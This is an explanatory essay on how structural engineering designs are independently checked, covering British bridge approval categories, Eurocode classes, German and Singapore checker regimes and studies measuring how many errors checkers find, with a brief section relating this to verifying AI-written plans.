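# What independent design checking in structural engineering shows about verifying AI-generated plans

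## What is an independent design check, and what is it meant to catch?

An independent design check is an examination of an engineering design by someone outside the design work, who judges separately whether the design is sound. Structural engineers, who work out whether buildings and bridges will stand up, rely on such checks because they can rarely test a full-size prototype until it breaks, as a car maker can. When a new structure opens to the public, the evidence for its safety consists mostly of calculations and drawings, so somebody has to find any mistakes in them by examining them. The designer is the person, firm or AI system that produces the design, and the checker is the person, firm or AI system that examines a design it did not produce.

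Structural failures rarely kill people. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* (Thoft-Christensen, 2007) puts the number of deaths in Britain in the early 1970s at about 14 a year, roughly half of them during construction. Structures usually fail because someone made a serious mistake, and design checks exist to catch the mistakes made before construction.

### From brief to building

A client's brief for a two-storey office with a steel frame might ask for desks upstairs, a workshop below and a water tank on the roof. The designer turns the brief into loads: the weight of the building itself, people and furniture, snow, and wind. The designer then builds an analysis model, a simplified version of the frame in which beams and columns become lines, and decides which joints can rotate and which stay rigid. Software calculates how much force each line carries. The designer uses those forces to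 choose a steel section for every beam and column, then works out the bolts, plates and welds that join them. Drawings record the result.

A fabricator turns the design drawings into shop drawings, the detailed drawings that workers follow to cut and drill the steel. The designer's firm reviews these before the contractor builds, often with a narrow aim. Crocker and Eatherton (2023), in *State of Internal Design Review Process in Structural Engineering*, interviewed 22 engineers from 16 American firms. In 11 of the 20 interviews, engineers said they looked for consistency with the design's intent, and only about a quarter described going through the shop drawings in detail. The designer's firm tends to review parts it has delegated to another firm even less closely, because the other firm's engineer has taken on the liability for them.

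Each stage takes the previous one as given. The model, the steel sizes and the shop drawings will all be consistent but wrong if the designer leaves the water tank out of the loads. A 2014 article in STRUCTURE magazine also describes design as lengthy and fragmented work, in which loads, layouts and assumptions may change along the way.

### Demand, capacity and the safety factor

At its core, the calculation compares demand, the force a part must carry, with capacity, the force it can carry before it fails. Suppose one ground-floor column in the office holds up 100 kilonewtons of permanent weight, about ten tonnes. People and furniture add another 100 when the floor above is as full as the designer expects it to get. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the European standard on the basis of structural design, recommends multiplying the permanent load by 1.35 and the variable load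 by 1.5. The demand is then 135 + 150 = 285 kilonewtons. If the column's capacity, reduced by a similar factor for uncertainty in the steel, is 320 kilonewtons, the column passes.

Those multipliers are safety factors (called partial factors in the European codes). They leave room for a slightly weak batch of steel, an unusually crowded floor, or a model that is a few per cent out. The forgotten tank weighs 150 kilonewtons and sits right above the column. With the tank included, the column carries 350 kilonewtons on a full day, which is more than its capacity of 320. On a quiet day it carries 250 and stands, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years.

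An error in the model can be more serious. Suppose the designer assumed that a beam braces this column at mid-height, but no such beam exists. The load at which a slender column buckles is inversely proportional to the square of its unbraced length. Without the beam, that length doubles, so the column's capacity falls to a quarter, or 80 kilonewtons, and the building's own weight is enough to make it collapse.

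Thoft-Christensen shows the same thing in terms of probability, treating both strength and load as variable. A steel member has an average strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre, with a standard deviation of 25. The load produces an average stress of 230, with a standard deviation of 43. The gap between the averages is 150 and the combined standard deviation is √(25² + 43²), or about 50, so the margin is three standard deviations and the chance of failure is about 0.0013. If a weaker grade of steel with an average strength of 280 is supplied by mistake, the margin shrinks to one standard deviation and the chance of failure rises to 0.16. Thoft-Christensen warns against reading much into the particular numbers. On these figures, though, a designer who wanted to make up for the weaker steel by size alone would need a member about 40 per cent larger, and would have to enlarge every member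 because nobody knows in advance where the mistake will occur.

An annex to *EN 1990* notes that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which partial factors do not account for. Thoft-Christensen points out that the statistical models of load and strength engineers use to assess these factors assume certain standards of design checking, quality control, inspection and maintenance. The factors are therefore meaningful only if, among other things, designs are checked. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as the European codes were introduced, went further and argued that too much emphasis on partial factors "disguises the real risk of failure", which in their view is gross error.

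Higher safety factors in design codes absorb some mistakes, as Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) acknowledge in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, but do not change how often people make mistakes or how large the mistakes are. Under one set of assumptions, with gross errors in 5 per cent of structures, Thoft-Christensen found that adding strength to allow for the errors changed the expected total cost of building and failure by at most 15 per cent. Small increases in the factors would not have prevented most of the failures that investigators have studied, and Thoft-Christensen concludes that a larger share of the money should go into control, inspection and checking.

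### What goes wrong in a design

Thoft-Christensen defines a gross error as a major or fundamental mistake in planning, designing, building, using or maintaining a structure that could cause it to fail. A design check will not find errors made by the contractor or the owner, such as a slab built 100 millimetres thick where the drawings call for 150, or a house turned into a public library without anyone reassessing the floors. Design errors vary considerably in how visible they are.

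Slips in the working are the easiest errors to spot. A designer reads kilograms as newtons and understates a load roughly tenfold, or a drawing shows 20-millimetre reinforcing bars where the calculation called for 40-millimetre ones, which leaves a quarter of the steel. Anyone can find these slips by comparing the right two pages. Mistakes in the inputs are harder to spot. If the designer has overlooked groundwater pressure or missed a layer of soft soil, every line of the calculation may still be correct. Mistakes of concept, where the designer never considered how the structure would fail, are the hardest. A beam can be more than strong enough in ordinary bending and still twist and bow sideways if nothing restrains its compressed edge. A designer who does not know about this will leave it out of the calculation, and nothing on the page will look wrong.

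Conceptual mistakes are a common cause of building failures. Thoft-Christensen cites an analysis of 120 failures in which lack of experience lay behind more than 60 per cent, and in about half the main cause was a failure to appreciate the relevant design concepts. Sometimes the whole profession lacks the knowledge. Before engineers knew about metal fatigue, for example, no checker could have raised it. More often, the designer lacks knowledge that others in the profession have, and a checker who has it can help.

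"Human error" is a loose label. Ren and colleagues note that many studies attribute 60 to 90 per cent of structural failures to it. They think the figure is so high partly because investigators stop once they have found a person who made a mistake, without asking about the deadline, budget or missing information behind it. The figure supports the case for checking, but it is little help in identifying which check would have worked.

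### Who checks, and what they can see

The first check is *self-checking*. The designer knows every assumption, including those that never reached the drawings, and can review the work faster than anyone else. But a designer who misunderstood the brief will probably misunderstand it in the same way when checking. Hanson (2006), in *Quick Methods*, asked 35 practising engineers how they had come across unreasonable results. In 28 of 67 specific instances, engineers caught their own mistakes, and the other 39 involved a second person. Hanson cautions that senior engineers spend much of their time reviewing others' work, and that people may prefer not to volunteer their own mistakes, so the split doesn't show which method works better. The Institution of Structural Engineers, the British professional body, has a *Calculation model design and check certificate* with one statement that the designer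 has self-checked the work and separate ones for a check of the data, methods, results and outputs.

An *overview check* is a quick test of whether the concept and the main results are plausible. Hanson compiled ten questions for it. Does the building weigh what you would expect? Do the sideways forces at the base add up to the sideways loads applied? Is a steel beam's depth near a twenty-fourth of its span? Can you trace a load path, an unbroken route for each force down to the foundations? A checker can answer these quickly without the designer's calculations, which makes them useful for finding large mistakes in a computer model. In the office building, adding up the forces under all the columns would expose a missing floor, but the estimate is rough enough that a missing water tank might go unnoticed and an undersized bolt certainly would.

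Hanson's last question is whether the main members resemble those in similar projects. Brosnan (2008), in *Human Error and Structural Engineering*, was surprised that a researcher would recommend looking at other projects' drawings as a check, since engineers already tend to fit familiar solutions to new problems. The objection seems right for unusual structures but too strong for ordinary ones, where a beam half the normal depth is worth questioning.

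A *detailed check* goes through the calculations and drawings, or repeats the analysis, and should find errors such as a wrong bar size, a slip in units or a mistake with a bolt. If the designer's list of loads omits a tank, a checker who accepts the list and verifies everything after it will still confirm that the column is fine. A checker who starts from the client's brief will ask about the tank. Brosnan compares engineers to proofreaders, who cannot follow a novel's plot and catch its misspellings at the same time, and recommends two separate passes, one through the numbers and one through the design as a whole. *Checking Models in Structural Design* surveyed the effectiveness of self-checking, independent detailed checking and overview checking, since the share of errors each process finds has to be measured rather than assumed from its reputation.

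*Peer review* is the usual American name for an independent check by another firm. The term describes who does the check more than how thorough it is. Crocker and Eatherton found that internal review was standard on projects of every kind, while peer review was more common for very complicated or novel designs. Under New York City's *Structural Design* (2022), a chapter of the city's building code, the peer reviewer confirms the design loads and assumptions, looks for a complete load path and checks that the plans accommodate major mechanical items, so the reviewer should notice a roof tank. The reviewer makes independent calculations only for "a representative fraction" of the systems, members and details, so a connection outside that sample can reach the building site without anyone outside the design firm having calculated it. Stairs, cladding and other secondary items are not reviewed.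 The reviewer must accept or reject the design's compliance with the code, without conditions, but the report is legally an opinion. The engineer of record, the licensed engineer legally answerable for the design, remains solely responsible for it.

The last party is the *approving authority*, the public body that must accept a design before construction. Its officials can stop a project but may see very little of the engineering. In New York they cannot approve a building that needs peer review until they have a favourable report, but according to a bulletin from New York City (2015), the report need not include the supporting calculations, which stay in the reviewer's files. Hawkins, a forensic engineering consultancy, describes cases in which each member was strong enough on its own to pass the authority's plans check, but the building's safety depended on how the members were positioned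 relative to their supports, or on the order of construction. The preliminary design had left these matters open, and the builder went ahead without asking.

Thus, the more independent reviewers are, the less of the design they tend to see. The designer sees the most but is the least independent, while the official furthest from the work may see only a conclusion. Rules that match the level of checking to the structure's risk are meant to secure enough independence and enough depth.

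### When an AI system is the designer

An AI-written plan is a design, calculation or course of action that comes mainly from an AI system and that people are to carry out or approve. An AI system might take the brief for the office and return the frame, the member sizes and the drawings. The plan could also be unrelated to construction, such as a procedure for moving a hospital's records to new computers. Like a structural engineer checking a design, whoever has to approve such a plan must judge a long piece of work that they did not do, when a full trial may be impossible and a mistake could hurt people.

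In an engineering office, the reviewer is normally more experienced than the designer, and much of what a reviewer contributes is knowledge the designer lacks. With an AI system, the designer could be the more capable of the two, or may soon be. Some checks would still work. A junior engineer can confirm that the forces under the columns add up to the weight of the building, no matter how clever the designer was. Judging whether the designer has thought of every way the structure could fail would be harder, because the checker has to know what those ways are. The question is therefore what a checker can establish about work it did not produce, especially when the designer is more capable.

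## How do the rules decide how much checking a design gets, and who does it?

Britain's rules for checking bridges grew out of four collapses between November 1969 and November 1971. All four bridges were made of steel box girders, which are long hollow beams of thin steel plate, and all failed during construction. The first, over the Danube in Vienna, buckled soon after workers joined its two halves, but nobody died. In June 1970, at Milford Haven in Wales, a plate inside the box crumpled above a pier as the crew moved a new section out along the unfinished span, and four men died. That October, a 112-metre span of the West Gate Bridge, over the Yarra in Melbourne, fell and killed 35 workers. In 1971, a bridge over the Rhine at Koblenz collapsed and killed 13 people.

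Thin steel plates can buckle under compression long before the steel reaches its full strength, and the plates under compression in a half-built bridge may differ from those in the finished one. A beam that will eventually rest on a support at each end may stick out from only one of them for weeks during construction. Its lower plates are then squeezed, although in the finished bridge they would mostly be stretched. An engineer who checked only the finished bridge would miss this risk of buckling.

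The British government appointed a committee under Alec Merrison, a physicist, to examine how engineers designed and erected these bridges. The committee recommended an independent check of the permanent design and a separate check of the contractor's erection method and temporary works, which are the props, scaffolds and other structures that hold things up during construction. The current British standard, National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (CG 300, 2025), describes the changes the transport ministry then made. The ministry's engineers would continue to examine design criteria and methods, but not calculations. Designers would have to supply a certificate that someone independent had checked the design and the calculations. For all but minor structures, the ministry would also agree the type of bridge, the materials and the methods of analysis at an early stage,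 called approval in principle.

By 1974 the ministry also had a standard for independently checking erection proposals and temporary works on major bridges. The Highways Agency's *Technical Approval of Highway Structures* (2002) replaced it. As in the 1970s, public officials judge whether the designer's approach is right, and engineers outside the approving authority confirm that the calculations are correct.

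### The four British categories

CG 300 covers structures on, over or beside motorways and trunk roads, from long bridges to lighting columns. The rules described below come from version 0.2.1, which National Highways published in February 2025 and has since replaced. Standards for Highways, the website for British road standards, lists CG 300 among 52 documents that the highway authorities amended to match a rewritten set of construction contract documents. According to the site's *General Principles & Scheme Governance* page, CG 300 was republished in September 2025. The contract document paired with CG 300 concerns minor structures, so the amendment probably made little difference to the rules for large bridges. The four check categories were already in the 2002 standard.

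The designer proposes a category, and the approving authority agrees to it or sets a higher or lower one. These are the main criteria:

| Category | Structures that normally belong in it | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m; buried concrete boxes under 3 m wide with more than 1 m of cover; retaining walls from 1.5 m to 2.5 m high | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
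| 1 | Single spans from 5 m to 20 m with a skew under 25°; buried boxes up to 8 m wide; retaining walls from 2.5 m to 7 m high | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 2 | Anything that fits no other category | A team independent of the design team, possibly in the same organisation |
| 3 | Spans over 50 m; a skew over 45°; retaining walls of 14 m or more; at any size, movable bridges, suspension systems, post-tensioned concrete, difficult foundations, novel designs, high redundancy, or critical parts that are hard to inspect | A team from a separate organisation, which the authority must accept |

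Skew is the angle by which a bridge's crossing differs from a right angle. Post-tensioned concrete contains steel cables that workers tighten after the concrete hardens, and corrosion in those cables can be very hard to see. A structure with high redundancy has more routes for its loads than it needs, which makes it safer in some ways but makes it harder to calculate how much load each route carries.

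Designs in categories 0 and 1 must also have no departures from the road standards, which are design choices that conflict with the standards or that the standards do not cover. If the designer of a category 1 bridge later wants a departure, the authority reviews the category and will typically move the bridge to category 2.

For example, a 2.5-metre-wide concrete box that carries a stream under a road, with 1.5 metres of earth above the box, belongs in category 0. The designer does not need an approval in principle, and a colleague in the same office can check the design.

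An 18-metre road bridge that crosses a lane at a right angle, in a single span, is in category 1. If the lane is widened and the span grows to 22 metres, the bridge moves to category 2 and needs a separate check team, because it is too long for category 1 and has no feature that calls for category 3. The same would happen if the span stayed at 18 metres but the bridge crossed at a skew of 30 degrees.

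A 40-metre footbridge hung from cables is under the 50-metre limit, but its suspension system puts it in category 3, so another organisation has to check the design. A plain steel beam footbridge of the same length would normally be in category 2.

### What the checker does, and what the authority sees

For categories 1 to 3, the designer first writes the approval in principle, which records the criteria for the design. The authority normally receives it with a location plan, a general arrangement drawing and the relevant parts of the ground investigation. National Highways tells designers to leave out calculations and detailed drawings, and the authority will not review any that are included. For categories 1 and 2, the authority can waive the approval in principle where it would add nothing. Once agreed, an approval in principle is valid for three years.

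The checker then builds their own analysis model and does their own calculations, without exchanging calculation sheets with the designer. The two may use different methods. To build a model from the drawings, the checker has to decide where the beams are, and so has a good chance of noticing that one is missing. A checker reusing the office designer's model would copy the mid-height brace that does not exist. The checker must also confirm that the drawings match the calculations.

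The separation isn't complete, because National Highways allows the designer and checker to consult each other to make sure their results are comparable. Without this consultation, they could waste weeks on a difference that came from measuring a load at two different points. But if they get different answers and talk until they agree, the engineer who was right may give way.

Designers must also now agree the design criteria with the checker before the authority sees them. The checker can therefore object to a poor concept before anyone has spent months developing it. But a checker who has signed the designer's assumptions at the outset may be less inclined to question them later. Under the standard, a checker who finds that the agreed criteria need to change must report it to the designer and the authority. If the designer and checker cannot settle a disagreement, they must tell the authority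 immediately.

The designer and checker sign certificates when the design and check are finished. Designing Buildings Wiki's *Design and Check Certificates* describes a single combined certificate for categories 0 and 1, and separate design and check certificates for categories 2 and 3. Construction cannot start until the authority has accepted them. The designer and checker keep all their responsibility after acceptance, including for the accuracy of the calculations. *Design Check Liability* explains that an independent checker certifies the design and cannot vouch for the structure as built unless their brief also includes supervising construction.

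National Highways asks every checker, whatever the category, to examine all aspects of the design comprehensively. The category therefore changes who does the check much more than how much they look at. A British checker of a small bridge may share an office, a manager and a deadline with the designer, but is still supposed to go through everything. New York's peer review requires more independence but only sample calculations.

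The 2002 standard also warned against confusing technical approval with quality assurance, which formalises and records good management practice. A firm can follow all its procedures and still design a bridge that collapses. The Highways Agency said that quality assurance supplements technical approval but is in no way a substitute for it.

CG 300 leaves the checker's payment to the contract. For category 3, the designer proposes the checking firm, and the authority decides whether it has enough experience and competence. In practice, the designer, or the contractor who employs the designer, often hires and pays the checker. The designer of the Florida footbridge that collapsed in 2018 had hired the reviewer. A checking firm hired this way wants to be hired again, and a designer under pressure will prefer a checker who is quick, cheap and easy to deal with. It helps that the authority can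 refuse a firm that isn't competent enough, but a competent firm can still do a superficial check for a low fee.

### Temporary works

CG 300 sorts temporary works mainly by whom a failure could hurt. Type N works cannot affect the client's or anyone else's property, or any person outside the main contractor's control, and are checked under the contractor's own procedures. Type S works do not affect the public but need an independent check of their effect on the permanent structure, and they take that structure's category. Type P works could affect a road or another place open to the public, and are in category 2 or 3 unless the authority agrees that the risk is relatively minor.

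Type N works, which endanger only construction workers, get the lightest outside control. The people killed at Milford Haven and West Gate were construction workers, but those bridges would have been at least type S because the way they were erected put the permanent structure itself at risk. They would also have had the full category 3 check that spans of that length require. The rule leaves a gap in more ordinary work, such as a deep trench support or a tall scaffold on a closed site. The authority can move such a proposal from type N to type S, or from S to P, but only if it knows about the proposal, and it receives a list of temporary works only if it asks.

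Contractors across British construction more generally follow BS 5975, the national standard for temporary works, which has its own categories from 0 to 3. These range from standard solutions in category 0 to complex or innovative schemes in category 3, which another organisation checks. In category 2, the checker must not have taken part in the design or been consulted by the designer, which is stricter than requiring the checker to be in a different team.

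The contractor normally arranges and pays for all of this. Temporary works cost money but don't form part of the finished structure, and a crew often can't start the next day's work until the check is done. The contractor has an incentive to check the works properly because it suffers directly if they fail, but that incentive competes with the pressure to avoid an immediate delay.

### Europe's consequence classes

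The European codes, or Eurocodes, start from what would happen if the structure failed. An annex to the 2002 edition of EN 1990 defines three consequence classes. Farm buildings that people rarely enter are in the lowest, homes and offices in the middle, and grandstands and concert halls in the highest.

For a 50-year life, the annex recommends safety margins of at least 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3 standard deviations for the three classes, from lowest to highest. These correspond to calculated chances of failure of about 1 in 2,000, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 117,000. The figures leave out gross errors, so the annex also gives a level of design supervision for each class. In the lowest class, designers can check their own work. In the middle class, someone else checks it under the firm's usual procedures, and in the highest class, a different organisation checks it.

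An ordinary office building is in the middle class, and no one outside the designer's firm has to check it. The classes don't depend on how novel a design is, so a concert hall with an experimental roof has the same supervision level as one with a conventional roof.

The 2023 edition of EN 1990 extends the scale to five consequence classes. It also grades the designer's qualifications and experience separately from the level of checking. This improves on the older scheme, because a check by another firm does not make up for a designer who lacks the skills for the job, and even an experienced designer can leave out a water tank.

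Neither edition specifies who should appoint or pay the checker, so two countries could apply the same supervision level and give their checkers quite different reasons to be strict.

### Germany and Singapore

In Germany, checking structural designs is a recognised profession. A *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer, is a senior structural engineer whom the state has individually approved after long experience and an assessment of competence. The model building code, on which the German states base their own laws, requires a check of the structural calculations for buildings in the two highest classes, broadly those whose top floor is more than seven metres above the ground.

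A smaller building also needs a check if it fails a list of simplicity criteria. These include clear ground conditions and load-bearing walls that run straight down to the foundations. A two-storey house would fail, for example, if an upper load-bearing wall rested on the middle of a floor.

In much of Germany, the building authority appoints the checking engineer, who acts on its behalf. The building's owner pays, on a fee scale based on the value and difficulty of the structure. The checker therefore doesn't need to please the designer and can't win work by undercutting rivals. Some states let the owner commission the checker for certain buildings, which brings back some of the pressure to please, though the checker still needs state approval and the fee scale still applies. The weakness of a fixed fee is that a checker who spends an extra week on a worrying joint earns no more for it,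 so the system relies heavily on professional pride and the threat of losing state approval.

Singapore built its system after the six-storey Hotel New World collapsed in 1986, killing 33 people. An inquiry found that the designer had left the building's own weight out of the calculations. Anyone who had independently added up the loads would have noticed. The law that followed requires developers to appoint an accredited checker, an engineer on a government register, for most building works. Before the government approves the structural plans, the checker must review them, make original calculations for the key structural elements and certify the result to the government. Checkers may not have a professional or financial interest in the project, and an accredited organisation must check larger projects.

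In Singapore, the developer still chooses and pays the checker. The checker therefore has a client who wants a quick approval, as British category 3 checkers often do, but that client is usually the developer rather than the designer. A developer who will own the building has more reason to want it sound than one who plans to sell it. To counter the pressure for quick approval, the government controls the register of checkers and holds them criminally liable if they neglect their duties. Japan also added official control to a system in which the applicant pays, introducing a second check for larger buildings after a forgery scandal in 2005.

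Germany's arrangement seems the best protected against pressure from the designer. But it needs enough senior engineers willing to check designs for a scheduled fee, and an authority competent to choose among them. The comparison also doesn't show how many errors each system finds, because even a checker who is free to object can miss errors.

### Ordinary buildings in Britain

For ordinary buildings, English law has no equivalent of CG 300's categories. A building control body, either the local council or a private approver, charges the applicant to judge whether the plans comply with the building regulations. For most buildings the developer can choose between the two, so private approvers compete for business from the developers whose plans they judge. Parliament removed that choice for tall residential buildings after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, and a national regulator is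 now the building control body for them.

Public control has its own incentive problem. IStructE's *Building regulations control*, from 1997, reports the experience of Ian Anderson, who checked calculations for a local authority. Neighbouring authorities varied widely in capability and staff numbers, and their budgets were often inadequate. Anderson also found that inexperienced people often prepared the calculations and relied on the authority to find possible errors, which made it an unpaid part of the design process.

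Some of the mistakes were in very small jobs. Builders converting lofts removed walls with little awareness that they also helped keep the house stable. Each house in a terrace relies partly on its neighbours for stability, so the end house may need a new frame if these walls are removed. A loft conversion would be at the bottom of almost any scheme that grades jobs by size, consequence or price.

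People still make this complaint. Construction Management, a trade magazine, reports that the Institution of Civil Engineers issued guidance because building control officers and engineers found too many submissions full of mistakes. In one example, the foundation design for a seven-storey building did not account for the wind tipping it over. Both accounts come from people who see the bad submissions, so they don't measure how common such errors are. They do show that a public check can attract work that the designer should have checked first.

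The Institution of Structural Engineers has tried to give building designers something closer to the highway system. Dundar (2026), in *Checking regime for permanent building works*, sets out categories of checking based on risk and proportionality. In the second article in the series, Dundar describes what a checker should look at during the early, concept and detailed design stages, and how to preserve a record of the design. Checking by stages makes sense because changing the concept is expensive once the drawings are complete. But the articles are only guidance. A design firm normally pays for internal checks out of its own fee, so it can offer a lower price if it spends less time checking, and the client probably won't be able to tell that it did. A client who wants an outside firm to check the design has to pay extra.

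### Should size decide?

The argument for checking some designs more strictly than others is that good checkers are scarce and their time is better spent where it prevents more harm. An outside check is worth paying for if p × s × L is greater than its cost. Here p is the chance that the design contains a mistake serious enough to cause a collapse, s is the share of such mistakes that the outside check would find and an in-house check would miss, and L is the loss if the structure collapses.

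To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the outside check costs £10,000 and s is a quarter. For a small culvert with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake and a possible loss of £1 million, the check is worth £250. For a large bridge with the same chance of a mistake and a possible loss of £100 million, it is worth £25,000. For a conventional footbridge with the same chance of a mistake and a possible loss of £5 million, it is worth £1,250. If the footbridge's design is so new that the chance of a serious mistake rises to 1 in 100, the check is worth £12,500, which is more than it costs. The check's value depends on both consequence and novelty, which is an argument for CG 300's mixture of criteria over the Eurocode's classes. The value is also proportional to s, so a different s could change which designs justify the check.

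Size is easier to measure than any of these quantities and is a reasonable stand-in for some of them. If the load per metre stays the same, the bending in a simple beam grows with the square of its span, so a 20-metre span has to resist 16 times as much bending as a 5-metre one. The bending at the foot of a retaining wall grows roughly with the cube of its height, so a 7-metre wall has to resist about 22 times as much as a 2.5-metre wall. Larger structures also tend to have more people on or under them. A fixed threshold is also hard to dispute, which helps when the person proposing the category would rather not pay for a more extensive check.

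The problem with the thresholds is that nothing about a structure changes suddenly when it crosses one. Lengthening a beam's span from 19.9 to 20 metres increases the bending by about 1 per cent, but moves the check from a colleague to a separate team. A 6-metre retaining wall is in category 1 by height whether it stands above a school playground or an empty field. A conventional 55-metre bridge must be checked by another organisation even if the designer has built many of that type, while a 45-metre bridge with one unfamiliar joint may not need to be, unless somebody recognises the joint as unconventional.

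Designers also know where the thresholds are, so one who wants to avoid a separate check team can keep a span just under 20 metres and stay within the standards. Shorter spans and familiar details are often safer, so the grading encourages cautious design as well as requiring more checks on the designs that remain above the thresholds. The problem is that a designer can also keep the category down by describing an unusual feature as an ordinary one.

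National Highways treats the category boundaries as flexible. The authority is meant to decide each borderline case on its merits, considering the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the costs over the structure's life, so it can put the wall above the playground in a higher category. Germany handles such cases more mechanically, with a short list of simplicity criteria for how a small building carries its loads. The German method seems the better safeguard for small structures, because an official who sees hundreds of minor applications is unlikely to study each one for hidden complications.

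Both methods still depend on someone, usually the designer, describing the structure correctly before the check begins. A builder who does not realise that a wall is holding up the end of a terrace will describe the job as a simple loft conversion, and the same mistake that makes the design dangerous will put it in the category with the lightest check.

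## What share of design errors do checkers find?

The value of a check depends on its checking efficiency, which is the share of the errors present that it finds. If a design contains ten errors and the checker finds six, the efficiency is 0.6.

The checker's notes list the six errors found, but on a real project nobody would know that there were ten. Some of the missed errors appear years later, when a floor sags or a wall cracks, and others never do. The surest way to know the total is to put the errors in the design on purpose.

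### What project records can show

There are more records of real projects, but they are a poor substitute. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) covers 275 errors that consulting engineers and government agencies in North America reported to a committee of the American Concrete Institute. About half of the errors began in the design. Roughly three-quarters were found because the structure collapsed (39 cases) or cracked, leaked, settled or showed some other sign of distress (172 cases). Only 11 of the 275 were found before construction.

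Even if all 11 were design errors, they would be only about 8 per cent of the design errors in the survey. But an engineer who spots a wrong bar size on a drawing corrects it, and probably won't report it years later as an error in a concrete structure. Suppose checkers catch 900 of every 1,000 design errors, and people report about 50 of the 100 missed errors to a survey but only 5 of the 900 caught. Based on the survey, checkers would appear to catch 9 per cent of errors, when they actually catch 90 per cent.

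Fraczek's figures are more useful for showing what happens to a design error after the check. People found nearly three-quarters of the construction errors during construction, but most of the design errors only once the building was in use. A builder can see that a reinforcing bar is out of place. But if the drawing specifies too few bars, the work will match the drawing, and there may be no good opportunity to notice the error until a crack appears.

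Researchers can also review failures to judge which errors a further check could have caught, as Matousek and Schneider did in Switzerland (*Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, 1976). Such studies help identify where an extra check would have been useful. But the people judging whether an error was catchable already know what failed, unlike a checker working through 200 pages of calculations. The cases also leave out every error that a check caught in time, so researchers can't use them to estimate what share checkers usually find.

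Records from an approving authority have the opposite gap, because they list the errors officials found but not the ones they missed. Kaindl and Kolbitsch (2008), in *Planungsfehler und ihre Auswirkungen auf den Gebäudebestand*, reviewed the building authority's spot checks on 30 larger projects in one Vienna district between 1997 and 2007. They identified 50 typical defects in the submitted plans. The four that concerned stability had an average frequency of 18 per cent, and the ten that concerned materials and construction averaged 53 per cent. Missing or inadequate protection against falls was the most common problem, at 80 per cent.

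Kaindl and Kolbitsch call these figures a lower limit because architects had corrected many defects after informal, unrecorded meetings with the authority, and the officials only checked samples. The study shows that plans often reach an authority with mistakes in them, as British building control officers also complain. But the percentages depend partly on how thoroughly the authority checked, since a closer check would have found more defects in the same plans. In Germany, *Influence of human error on structural reliability* (Brehm, Hertle and Wetzel, 2017) calculates how much each human error in practical examples of designs reduced the structure's reliability. That helps show which errors matter, but chosen examples can't show how often checkers find them.

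### Errors planted on purpose

In the 1980s Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers, two engineering researchers in Australia, tried to measure how well checkers find errors, using calculations where the researchers knew how many errors there were. They placed several errors in a set of wind load calculations for a low-rise frame and asked practising structural engineers to check them. They then compared which errors the engineers found with the size of each error, its effect on the design, and the time spent checking.

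A small design error can have a greater effect than a large one. Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so a designer who takes a speed 10 per cent too low gets pressures 19 per cent too low on every wall and the whole roof. Another designer might get the pressure on one small area wrong by half and end up with the same steel, because a different load determines the size of the beam there. A checker who finds only the second error leaves the more dangerous one in the design.

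The share of errors found also depends on how long the checker spends. In a simple model, each hour of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. If the first hour finds half, the second brings the total to 75 per cent and the third to 87.5 per cent. Real checking may not follow this pattern. A checker may spend the first hour working out how the building stands up, and extra hours won't help a checker who doesn't know about a particular kind of failure. The wind-load results suggested that earlier published models were too simple.

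In *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989), Stewart and Melchers fitted separate mathematical models to self-checking, detailed checks and overview checks to examine the effects of error size, time and experience. For self-checking, they used undergraduate engineering students' examination answers and the reassessment of those answers. For the other two, they used surveys of practising engineers. They found that relatively simple models could describe the parts of each process.

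They also called their data limited and their results preliminary. The students' results are the weakest part of the evidence. A student has minutes to look over an answer and little experience of what a sensible beam looks like, whereas a designer can come back to a calculation the following week. But an exam question gives the loads, so a student has much less chance to leave one out. It is hard to say whether the students' results make self-checking look better or worse than it is in an office.

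The engineers in the wind-load survey had a different advantage, because anyone who receives a short set of calculations from a researcher studying errors will suspect that it contains some. A checker in an office may have approved the last 20 designs from the same colleague without finding anything serious, and will probably read the next one with less suspicion. For this reason alone, the survey probably overstates the share of errors that ordinary checking finds.

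The survey was part of a wider programme, which *Human Error in Structural Design Tasks* describes as an attempt to collect basic data on errors in typical design work. In *Structural Design and Design Checking* (1989), Stewart and Melchers reviewed errors in calculating, looking up values in tables and interpolating between them. They compared those errors with the results for longer tasks, such as working out all the loads on a structure. The work also identified parts of some design codes that practitioners tended to misinterpret. A checker might make the same mistakes.

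### Simulating the designer

Researchers can use simulation to see where design errors fall, since they can't have the same building designed thousands of times. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) simulates the design of a concrete beam under an ordinary floor. The design has 11 steps, including looking up four values in the code, calculating the load and the beam's depth, reading the amount of steel off a chart, and choosing bars from a table. At each step, the computer draws a random number to decide whether the designer makes a mistake. If so, it draws the size of the mistake from a distribution.

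The error rate is 1.3 per cent for looking up a value in a table and for a one-step calculation. The rate for calculations grows in proportion to the number of steps, reaching 7.7 per cent for six steps. The calculation rate comes from a survey of undergraduates, while the 2 per cent rate for reading the chart comes from surveys of professional engineers. Across the whole beam, these rates add up to about 0.29 errors per design, and roughly a quarter of designs contain at least one error.

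The simulated designer also notices when a result looks unreasonable, and goes back to redo the earlier steps. Stewart counted the errors before and after these corrections:

| Kind of step | Errors per 1,000 beams before correction | Errors per 1,000 beams after correction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading the chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Looking up values in tables | 50 | 35 | 30% |
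| Choosing bars from a table | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| All steps | 285 | 76 | 73% |

Calculation errors are relatively easy to notice because some of them are enormous. A misplaced decimal point can make a beam ten times too deep. But someone who misreads a table usually picks the value next to the right one, which looks just as sensible. Table errors make up about a fifth of the errors at the start but more than three-fifths of those left after a quick check of whether the answer is plausible. The next checker therefore has fewer errors to find, but they are harder to see.

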